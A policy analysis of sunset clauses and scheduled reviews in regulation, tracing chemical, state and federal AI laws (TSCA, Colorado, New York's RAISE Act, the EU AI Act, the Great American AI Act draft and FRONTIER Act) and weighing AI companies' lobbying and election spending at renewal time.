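Baugus and Bose initially expected legislators to use the reviews mainly to collect favors from the professions. They looked for indirect signs, such as party leaders taking part in the reviews or a deciding committee more partisan than the legislature. Of the 25 states with enough information, only Alabama had both. They concluded that the evidence for their original theory was weak or absent in many states. This finding counts against the strongest versions of the rent-extraction argument, but they did not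 measure donations or lobbying in the months before a review, where the favors would be easiest to find.

They came to think that the reviews mostly help part-time legislators win back influence from the governor. Carl Parker, a Texas state senator, said legislators could hardly get answers about an agency's work unless the agency needed their votes to survive. Agencies have some reason to take this threat seriously, since Texas once let its dental board expire after the board failed to reach a compromise that legislators wanted. Adler and Walker hope Congress will provide this kind of oversight. It may not help safety, though, because an agency that has to please legislators also has to please those close to the industry.

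One study that Baugus and Bose cite, a 2009 dissertation by Jonathan Waller, does compare states with and without sunset laws. It found that states with sunset laws spent slightly less, but the difference was small enough to be chance. By contrast, a Nevada study estimated that Texas had saved $783.7 million over 27 years from reviews that cost $28.6 million. Both findings could be true if wasteful states were the most likely to adopt sunset laws. Either way, both studies are about money, and a state could save money by inspecting less.

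### Renewal by habit

Frank Fagan writes in the summary of the thesis *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation* that legislatures "simply rubber-stamped" most of the first wave of sunset laws as soon as they expired. Fagan, whose study with Firat Bilgel of 1,025 bills found that sunset provisions may help bills pass, says this changed in the early 2000s, when temporary tax cuts brought real disputes at renewal. The claim about rubber-stamping is a general judgment, not a count. If it is right, many renewals neither weaken a law, as critics of sunsets fear, nor make anyone reconsider it, as supporters hope.

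Fagan also argues that opposition may fade between renewals because a law can change what people regard as normal. A legislature can pass a temporary law, wait for habits to form, and then extend it against less resistance. An AI developer that has published safety reports for five years might not fight hard against having to continue. But this works only if companies comply early, and Kysar argued that a company expecting a rule to end may delay complying.

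Some temporary laws become harder to remove each time a legislature extends them. Eyal-Cohen (2021), in *Unintended Legislative Inertia*, follows the research tax credit from 1981 through several lapses, renewals and retroactive extensions until Congress made it permanent. Companies, trade associations, nonprofits and federal agencies came to have a stake in the credit, and each extension gave them more reason to defend it. Eyal-Cohen uses this history to argue against the theory that legislators keep laws temporary to extract money. If that were their main aim, they would not let so many temporary laws expire for good or become permanent. The objection has some force, but members of Congress used the research credit to raise funds for decades before making it permanent.

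A safety duty would probably have less of this momentum behind it. A tax credit pays the people who defend it, whereas a safety duty costs companies money and pays hardly anyone except the auditors and consultants who help them comply. Another of Eyal-Cohen's examples suggests that permanence offers limited protection even to a valuable benefit. Congress created a temporary tax credit for developing drugs for rare diseases in 1983 and made it permanent in 1997. In 2017 it cut the rate from 50 percent to 25 percent in a general tax bill, even though the credit had no expiration date that required Congress to act.

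### One chemicals law, before and after it had a deadline

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976 without an expiry date and hardly touched its main provisions for forty years. For most of that time, its permanence protected chemical companies. The act let tens of thousands of chemicals stay on the market unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could show an unreasonable risk, and the agency then had to choose the least burdensome remedy. In 1991 a federal appeals court relied on that requirement when it threw out most of the agency's asbestos ban, which had taken ten years to prepare. After that, the EPA hardly ever tried to ban an existing chemical under the act until Congress changed it.

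A renewal date might have made Congress repair the law sooner. It might also have led to forty years of extensions with the defects intact, or ended the law altogether. Congress rewrote it in June 2016 without a deadline, with large majorities from both parties. Chemical makers gained limits on state rules, which were growing in number, and the EPA gained stronger powers over chemicals already in use.

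The 2016 law also required the EPA to review every new chemical for unreasonable risk, where previously the agency had picked out the ones that looked most worrying. Congress kept the old 90-day limit for these reviews, and delays followed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fees to Administer Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026). The only important part of the law with an expiry date was the EPA's authority to charge companies fees to cover up to a quarter of certain costs, which lasted until September 30, 2026.

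The EPA depends much less on these fees than the FDA does on drug fees. From fiscal year 2019 to 2024, the EPA collected between $2.7 million and $5.5 million a year, except in 2021, when a new round of risk evaluations brought in $28.6 million. It expected $26.2 million for 2026 because another round was starting. In 2025 it spent $96.4 million of its ordinary funding on the program, so in most years it could lose the fees and keep nearly all of its money for this work.

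Industry groups still treated the deadline as an opportunity to change the law. In September 2025, a year before the deadline, more than 100 of them wrote to committee leaders asking for faster reviews and stricter scientific standards, according to Chemical Processing's *Industry Coalition Pushes for TSCA Changes as EPA Fee Authority Nears Expiration* (2025). The National Association of Manufacturers asked Congress to renew the fees and make several other changes. The American Chemistry Council's *Congress Must Act Improve TSCA Implementation Through Reauthorization of User Fees* warned that the EPA would lose "a key funding source" without a renewal. The Environmental Law Institute's *TSCA Legislative Action in 2026* reported that nearly everyone with an interest in the law supported the fees in some form, and that renewing them "opens the door" to changing the rest of the act.

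According to *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026), House and Senate committees held five hearings and, in early 2026, released drafts that would both renew the fees and revise the statute. The House draft would extend the fees for ten years and require the EPA to account for them in more detail. The Senate draft would extend them to September 2036. Senator Kevin Cramer told the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works (2026) that the Senate draft was meant to improve the review of new chemicals. Environmental groups warned that it would weaken safety protections, according to *TSCA Fee Reauthorization Forces Congress to Confront Chemical Review Reform*, a blog post by the chemical supplier Alliance Chemical.

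Both sides had a reasonable concern. New chemicals sometimes replace more toxic ones, so a slow review can keep a safer product off the market. But a hurried reviewer may miss a danger, as Carpenter and colleagues feared with drugs. Extra money might not solve this. According to the Congressional Research Service, complicated reviews don't necessarily go faster when an agency has more to spend.

Congress passed none of the proposed changes before the deadline. With the midterm elections approaching, it put them off, as Bergeson reported, and extended only the fees, to December 11. Aidala (2026), in *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thought that Congress might still renew the fees before the end of the year, partly because they raise revenue, but probably wouldn't change the substance of the law. By the end of November, another stopgap lasting until February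 or March looked most likely, according to Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*. If that stopgap also extends the fees, the chemical industry will have to take its requests to a Congress in which Democrats control both chambers.

In this case the deadline led to hearings, drafts and a coordinated lobbying campaign, but it has not yet led to a weaker rule. Some of the activity would have happened anyway, since companies had been complaining about slow reviews for years. The duties from 2016 also stay in force if the fees lapse, so people who oppose the drafts can wait.

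### Colorado rewrites its AI law

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. It had no expiry date. Developers and larger businesses would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, assess the risks regularly and publish detailed information about their systems. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC. Polis, the technology industry and the law's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, agreed to work on changes before it was due to take effect on February 1, 2026.

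The 2025 regular session ended without an agreement. In August Polis called legislators back, mainly to close a $750 million budget gap, and asked them to take up the AI law as well. They introduced four competing bills, and more than 150 lobbyists worked on them, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act*. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that consumer advocates, part of the technology industry and others reached a tentative deal. It collapsed the next morning over how far developers and the businesses using their systems should be liable for discrimination. Rodriguez blamed large technology companies, then amended the bill to only delay the start date. Polis signed it on August 28, moving the start date to June 30, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated*.

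Oduro (2025) warned in *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* that the technology industry now had another session to lobby for a weaker law or a repeal. That warning proved more accurate than Business Law Today's argument that the law's survival meant the technology companies hadn't won.

Polis convened a task force on the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. It met partly in private and released a draft in March 2026. On April 9 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the 2024 law, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. The US Justice Department also challenged the law, and the state's attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement. On May 1 legislators introduced a bill very close to the task force's draft. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to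 the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

The replacement law takes effect on January 1, 2027. A business must tell people when an automated system plays a material part in an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the business must explain the system's role within 30 days, and they can ask to correct wrong data and have a person reconsider. The replacement drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. People turned down by an automated system will learn more than they did before the law, but nobody has to test the system for discrimination first.

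Rodriguez also sponsored the replacement, and told colleagues that the original couldn't withstand the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies were spending, according to *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (Woodruff, 2026). This is a firsthand account from someone involved for two years, but Rodriguez also pointed to the Trump administration's opposition to AI regulation, and a consumer advocate on the task force said all sides had made concessions. Businesses clearly wanted the change and helped draft it, but it is harder to say how much their lobbying mattered compared with the lawsuit and the federal pressure.

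One provision of the new law does expire. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before suing. The task force had proposed up to 90 days, which Rodriguez called a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Companies' duties under the law are permanent, but if they want to keep this grace period, they will have to ask lawmakers to extend it.

### New York changes a bill after passing it

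New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covers frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models. Its sponsors gave up some provisions before the legislature voted. The bill as introduced, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, had a section protecting employees who report safety problems, but the version that passed in June 2025, also from the New York State Senate, does not. Outside audits were also dropped before passage, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Some accounts, including Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), date both losses to a later amendment.

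After the vote, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed scaling back the bill following lobbying by technology companies, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, a short summary of news coverage. MultiState reports that she threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. Assembly sponsor Alex Bores negotiated a compromise that kept several original provisions. Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In a memo, she said the original would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

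The amendment repealed the 2025 text and put a new article in its place. The main differences, mostly from Cooley's comparison, are:

| | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the fullest duties | Over $5 million in computing costs for one frontier model and over $100 million in total | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Illegal if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
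| Harm that counts | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Reporting serious safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger |
| Reports on risks from models used inside the company | None | Usually every three months |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

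The amendment weakened the law by narrowing its coverage, cutting the fines and dropping the ban on dangerous releases. The ban was the only provision here that could have kept a model off the market. Other changes strengthened the law, including the faster reports and a new office with broad power to write further rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* concludes that the core transparency requirements survived largely intact.

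Supporters of stricter rules can also reopen a permanent law. A later bill, published by the New York State Senate, would add outside verifiers and have the state's AI office update the rules for those verifiers as the science of catastrophic risk develops.

### Europe postpones its deadlines

The European Union's AI Act has review clauses but no general expiry date. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were to apply from August 2, 2026. Companies that build AI into regulated products, such as lifts or toys, had another year. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed a delay as part of the digital omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws.

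The Commission wanted the duties to start once the technical standards were ready, and no later than December 2, 2027, for most high-risk systems and August 2, 2028, for those in products. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed that the duties would start on those dates whether or not the standards are ready.

The companies got most of the delay they had asked for, partly because of lobbying and partly because the bodies writing the standards were behind schedule. A company can't easily prepare for a test when it doesn't know what the test will be. American railroads were in a similar position with train control in 2015, and in both cases the delay also rewarded companies that had put off preparing.

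### What an expiry date adds

All three AI laws changed within about two years of passage, before the duties in question took effect. Permanent rules look safer in the earlier bargaining example because supporters of a permanent rule at 7 can refuse every offer and keep their 7. Supporters of the three AI laws couldn't count on keeping the duties as written, because a court might have struck down Colorado's law, Hochul could have vetoed New York's bill, and in Europe the duties would have started without the standards.

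Suppose both sides in the example think a court has an even chance of striking down the permanent rule, which would leave strictness at 0. Without a deal, the safety side would end up 3.5 points from its ideal on average, so it would accept a rule of 3.5, and the industry side would offer exactly that if it wrote the bill. The industry side, whose ideal is 2, would also end up 3.5 points away on average, so the safety side could get 5.5 if it wrote the bill. When the rule was certain to expire, the results were 2 and 4. Permanence still moves the result 1.5 points toward the safety side's ideal, whichever side writes the bill, but that is much less than when the rule's future was secure.

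The AI laws were also new, and so at their most vulnerable. No company had yet paid the full cost of complying, so none had the reason Viscusi saw in the textile industry for defending the rules, and few members of the public had used their new rights. A permanent law that gets through this period may become easier to defend, as the pilot rule did. An expiring law needs a majority again at every renewal. By then companies will have paid some of the cost, which should help, but the event that prompted the law will be further in the past.

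For a law that starts out weak, setting a date when legislators must revisit it could be worth the risk. The people who wanted stronger chemical rules waited forty years for Congress to act, and supporters of New York's RAISE Act may want another chance to ban dangerous releases much sooner than that. A required review date would help them even if the law's existing duties didn't expire then.

When Colorado's talks failed in August 2025, the state kept its law and delayed the start date by five months. If the law had been due to expire that week, it would have lapsed, and the companies that objected to liability would have had no reason to resume negotiating.

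## Which AI rules expire or come up for scheduled review?

Few AI rules now in force have an expiry date. The clearest proposal to include one is the Great American AI Act, a draft bill released on June 4, 2026, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would put safety duties on frontier developers and block state laws on how companies develop AI models. Both parts would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

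The sponsors wrote in an op-ed that AI policy can be "built to last" only if both parties write it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The three-year limit on preemption seems to fit poorly with that aim, but it probably made preemption easier to defend. Trahan had already faced significant pushback over preemption, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

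### Three years from enactment

The 269-page draft covers subjects from job training to cybersecurity and would renew the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information. For many AI companies, though, the rules on frontier models matter most, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, its comparison of the draft with state laws.

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) has three sections that would each "cease to have effect 3 years after the date of enactment" unless Congress reauthorizes them first. Section 111 would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework, and every frontier developer to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. Section 112 would require the larger developers to hire a licensed outside organization at least twice a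 year to audit their compliance and judge whether their precautions were adequate. Section 121 contains the preemption provision.

Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office described the expiry date as a way of "forcing Congress to remain engaged on this issue" in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). That answer was only about the preemption, although the duties would end on the same day.

In practice, the main duties would last less than three years. Companies would have up to a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors, leaving about two years, or roughly four rounds of audits, before the expiry date. Preemption would start as soon as the bill became law. For up to a year, California probably couldn't enforce its own rule on safety frameworks, and the federal one wouldn't yet apply.

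### What would apply in year four

| Provision | Start | Position in year four if Congress does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Within a year | No federal duty |
| Incident reports | When the government opens a reporting channel, within 180 days | No federal duty |
| Outside audits | Within a year, then every six months | No federal duty, and nobody licenses the auditors |
| Legal basis for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Within 60 days | Ends |
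| Protection for whistleblowers | At once | Continues |
| Preemption of state laws on model development | At once | Ends |

CAISI is the Commerce Department body that tests advanced AI models. The department set it up without a specific statute, so it could probably keep the center open after a lapse. But the center would lose its power to license auditors and collect fees, as well as its $100 million annual authorization. The center's current appropriation is $15 million, according to Trahan's office.

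Companies would still owe fines for earlier violations, because a general federal statute preserves penalties after a temporary law expires. The government could sue in year four over something a company did in year three, but evidence might be harder to find. The draft's requirement that companies keep audit records for at least five years is in section 112 and would expire with it, when the oldest records would probably be about two years old.

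The whistleblower protection has no expiry date, but it covers people who report violations of federal AI law, and there would be far fewer violations to report once the duties lapsed. An engineer who revealed in year four that a company was ignoring its own safety framework might be reporting conduct that federal law no longer prohibited.

The draft's preemption clause doesn't address whether the displaced state laws would revive. They probably would, because preemption blocks enforcement of a state law but doesn't repeal it. In *Tua v. Carriere* (1886), the Supreme Court held that a federal bankruptcy act had only suspended Louisiana's insolvency law. When Congress repealed the federal act, the state law applied again without being reenacted.

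A state law passed during the three-year preemption would have weaker legal standing than an older one, because the draft also forbids states to "establish" such laws. A cautious legislature would wait until the preemption ended to pass its law, and passing it could take a year or more in states with short sessions. States might also need time to resume enforcing older laws if the officials responsible had moved to other work.

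Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the leading state laws that the draft would turn into national standards. If those standards lapsed and all three state laws revived, large developers would have to comply with each law separately again. The public would still lose some protection, because California and New York don't require outside audits. Illinois will require them every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster.

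The fallback is therefore much stronger than it was for the chemical-plant rules, but only if the duties and the preemption expire together. Each section has its own expiry sentence, so a later Congress could extend the preemption in a stopgap bill and let the duties lapse. Companies would then be subject to neither the federal duties nor the state ones.

### The FRONTIER Act drops the expiry dates

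Seven weeks later, the same six House members who had released the draft introduced a bill based on its frontier-model provisions. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) dates the introduction to July 23. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets no expiry date for the duties in sections 4 and 5 or for the preemption in section 9.

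| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Duties and preemption | Three years | No end date |
| State laws affected | Any that specifically regulate model development | Those that put duties on developers about disclosing catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports |
| Developers that need a licensed outside assessor | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
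| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Emergency orders to stop using a model | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |

The duties became permanent, but the strongest of them would cover fewer companies. A developer with $2 billion in revenue over three years would have needed a licensed assessor under the draft but not under the bill. It might still need an ordinary yearly audit, which checks whether a company follows its own framework but not whether the framework is adequate. The audit requirement applies to developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years.

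The July bill would also require the Commerce Department to review its rules on safety frameworks at least once a year and the thresholds for coverage at least every two years. The department could only raise the thresholds, so any change it made to them would weaken the law. Officials would have to consider more efficient training methods, which are usually a reason to lower a computing threshold. But if they concluded that dangerous models fell below a threshold, they would have to ask Congress to lower it.

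Orders issued under the emergency powers do expire. The commerce secretary could order a developer to stop developing, releasing or using a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days, and a final order after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding based on the facts at that time. As in the surveillance laws, the expiry dates limit an intrusive government power, while the companies' ordinary duties stay in place. Because the secretary could renew an order without a vote in Congress, one senator couldn't end it by objecting before a recess.

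The preemption clause is narrower than the draft's. It bars states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the listed areas. A state could argue that a law from 2025 isn't new, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, which suggests otherwise. A court might have to settle the question, and without an expiry date, its ruling would apply until Congress changed the law.

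### Reactions and revisions

*What They’re Saying*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, collects praise for the July bill. The consumer group Public Knowledge wanted binding rules instead of voluntary ones and called the bill the best proposal so far, according to the office's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that preemption without a sunset would be "permanently tying the hands of states". It also warned that preemption would start immediately, while the market for outside assessors would take years to develop. The bill's text supports the point about timing, because the largest developers would not have to hire an assessor until one year after the department first licensed one with room for a client, and the bill sets no deadline for that licensing. The yearly compliance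 audits would start sooner, generally within a year of enactment, so federal requirements would at least partly replace the states' rules before long.

A forum post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, criticized the loss of the whistleblower protections. The July bill would let any member of the public report a safety incident confidentially, but it wouldn't stop a company from firing an employee who did so. The complaint is strong because the protections had no expiry date and were the only part of the draft's safety regime that would have lasted beyond year three. The sponsors dropped them but removed the expiry dates from the other duties.

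In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the FRONTIER Act's six sponsors, pushed for a committee vote in September. He also wanted to add rules on containing models after the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill was still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

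On November 19, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. If Congress doesn't pass the bill in the next few weeks, it will die when the current Congress ends in January. The sponsors will then have to reintroduce it and can reconsider the expiry dates.

### The moratorium of 2025

The June draft paired preemption with federal duties. An earlier attempt, in a budget bill that the House passed by 215 votes to 214 in May 2025, would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years without setting any federal safety rules. The Senate requires every provision in such bills to affect spending or revenue, so Senator Ted Cruz's committee tied the ban to federal broadband money.

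At the end of June, Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. Blackburn's state, Tennessee, had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations. A day later she abandoned the deal and proposed removing the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Halving the ban to five years didn't win it enough support to pass. Its critics mostly objected that nobody would regulate AI while the ban was in force, and five years was still a long time to go without regulation. Senators have never voted on a three-year preemption with federal duties attached, so we can't tell from this vote whether they would reject one.

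### A defense bill every year

After that defeat, supporters of preemption turned to the defense authorization bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which the June draft would amend to give CAISI a legal basis, was part of the defense bill for fiscal year 2021.

In November 2025, House Republican leaders tried to put preemption in that year's bill, with President Trump's support. Members of both parties objected, and the leaders gave up in early December. In the same negotiations, lawmakers removed a Senate provision that Nvidia had lobbied against. It would have made chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China. Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

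Lawmakers dropped a provision that many AI companies wanted and another that the companies' critics supported but a major chipmaker opposed. They also dropped the self-driving car provisions from the 2026 transport bill.

Chip controls came up again in 2026. The Washington Sun reported on December 3 that lawmakers were seeking Trump's approval to move on stricter export controls, which Congress was considering for that year's defense bill. Adding the revised FRONTIER Act to the bill would be difficult so late in the year, since Trahan had not yet published the Act's full text as of November 19.

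Congress can change AI law every year through the defense bill, even when no AI law is about to expire. Supporters of an expiring duty would have to watch that bill for riders and also find a bill to carry its renewal.

### Utah renews and narrows its law

Utah's legislature has already renewed the state's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act once. The act took effect on May 1, 2024, and was due to expire on May 1, 2025. It required businesses to tell customers who asked that they were dealing with generative AI. People in licensed occupations, such as doctors, had to disclose this without being asked. The act also created an AI office that can temporarily relax state rules for a company testing a product.

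In 2025 legislators moved the expiry date to July 1, 2027. In a separate bill, they narrowed the disclosure duty. A customer now has to make a clear and unambiguous request to trigger it, and licensed professionals have to volunteer the information only in high-risk interactions, such as when an AI system collects health data or gives advice that people may rely on for an important financial decision. Companies whose AI systems identify themselves throughout a conversation are also safe from penalties.

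Narrowing the duty weakened the rule, although the old version may have produced many unnecessary notices. The approaching expiry date gave legislators a reason to return to the subject after only one year. They passed the extension separately, so the deadline didn't force them to accept the narrower duty. After the AI office studied mental health chatbots, legislators also passed a law that makes companies disclose that the chatbot is not human and restricts what they can do with users' data.

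A year was too short to learn much about how the disclosure rule worked. The longer extension gives Utah more time to collect evidence. The new date falls a few months after the legislature's 2027 regular session, which begins in January.

### Review dates in California, New York, Illinois and Europe

California's SB 53 has no expiry date, but the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year. Its first recommendations to the legislature on how to define "frontier developer" and "frontier model" are due by January 1, 2027. The law's computing threshold is an obvious place to start, because Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models fell below it.

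The June draft would have given CAISI's director a similar job from 2028 and a duty to identify gaps in the center's own powers. The July bill replaced this with the threshold reviews that can only reduce coverage. The bill's preemption would also leave California's recommendations with little purpose, since the state could no longer enforce the rules the department reviews.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, also without an expiry date. The state's new AI office must publish annual reports and can write further rules, so it can correct some problems without another vote in the legislature. Illinois has scheduled annual outside audits of companies' conduct. These could show legislators whether the law is working, but they are not reviews of the law itself.

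The EU's AI Act has a much more detailed schedule. Under Article 112, as passed in 2024, the European Commission must consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. By August 2, 2028, and every four years after that, it must evaluate whether the act needs new categories of high-risk use, among other questions. It must also review the whole act by August 2, 2029, and every four years after that, and propose amendments if it thinks they are appropriate.

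The delays Europe agreed to in 2026 will limit what the Commission can learn by 2028. Most high-risk duties will have applied for only eight months when the first evaluation is due, and those for AI in regulated products will start that day. The Commission proposed the delays almost three years before the first major evaluation, which also shows that a law can change before its scheduled review.

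The Commission's power to update certain details of the AI Act by itself has an expiry date. These details include the list of high-risk uses and the computing threshold for the most capable general models, which the Commission can raise or lower. The power runs for five years from August 1, 2024. The usual default is reversed, so the power renews automatically for another five years unless the European Parliament or the member states object at least three months before it ends.

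## How much leverage would AI companies have at a renewal?

If Congress passed a frontier AI law in 2027 with the June draft's three-year limit, it would come up for renewal in 2030. The Congress elected in 2028 would handle the renewal, under a president who took office in 2029. The companies' behavior in 2025 and 2026 is therefore only a rough guide to their leverage then, though it is the best available.

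### Lobbying money

Washington lobbyists earned a record of almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Big technology companies spend the most on lobbying overall. In 2025 Amazon spent $17.89 million, Google's parent Alphabet $13.10 million and Microsoft $9.36 million, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Nvidia spent $4.9 million, seven times its 2024 total. The company totals overstate spending on AI lobbying because the largest companies also lobby on matters such as digital taxes and content moderation, as Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) points out.

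The specialist AI developers spend less on lobbying, but their budgets are growing quickly. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million and Anthropic $3.53 million, according to federal disclosures. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent more in those six months than in all of 2025, and that its lobbyists worked on issues including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards.

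The public side has far less money. Fortune (2026) reported that eleven technology companies spent $20 million on lobbying in the first three months of 2026, including $7.1 million from Meta. That is more than CAISI's appropriation for the whole year. But lobbying budgets mostly measure access to lawmakers. The industry also spent heavily in 2025, and the moratorium on state AI laws that many AI companies wanted still failed.

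### Election money

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The two main opponents were the networks Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, which opposes federal attempts to freeze state laws "without adequate federal safeguards",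 according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

Their biggest contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores, a prominent advocate of AI rules, lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

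Leading the Future did badly in close races in November. Its super PACs spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Some headlines exaggerate the defeat. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI money had lost nine of the 12 competitive races with a result by the next morning. But the crypto industry spent more than $64 million of the losing money on a single race, the Ohio Senate election. The pro-safety side won a Colorado House race, where Manny Rutinel unseated a Republican whom Public First had spent $600,000 opposing.

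Close races are also a poor measure of what the money might buy at a renewal. By late October, only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarizing an analysis by The Intercept. Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. White has described similar spending by crypto groups as a way to buy or reward loyalty. A member from a safe seat is likely to still be in Congress when a law expires, and may by then chair the committee that drafts the renewal.

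### Knowledge that legislators lack

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), asking how the industry might capture US regulation. Fifteen cited agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems policymakers discuss and how they understand those problems. Thirteen cited direct advocacy, ten cited influence over academic research, and nine cited information management. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favored some goals over others.

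The sample of seventeen people is small, and the counts show how many of them mentioned a channel, not how much that channel changed any law. The study also predates the AI super PACs. It is still useful early evidence because it suggests that spending totals miss much of the companies' influence.

More recent work points the same way but measures little. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, a few companies hold most of the resources, and regulators know less than the industry does. Policymakers who recognize their ignorance then turn for help to companies with a stake in the answer. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) studies the public comments that companies and others use to give regulators evidence. In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies use "AI safety" to resist oversight.

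A renewal every three years would make the information gap worse. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote in his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that models had gone in four years from barely producing a line of working code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. At a renewal, legislators would be judging systems very different from the ones the law first covered, and the developers would know the newest systems best. For example, Anthropic disclosed on November 30 that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but outsiders learned of it only because the company told them.

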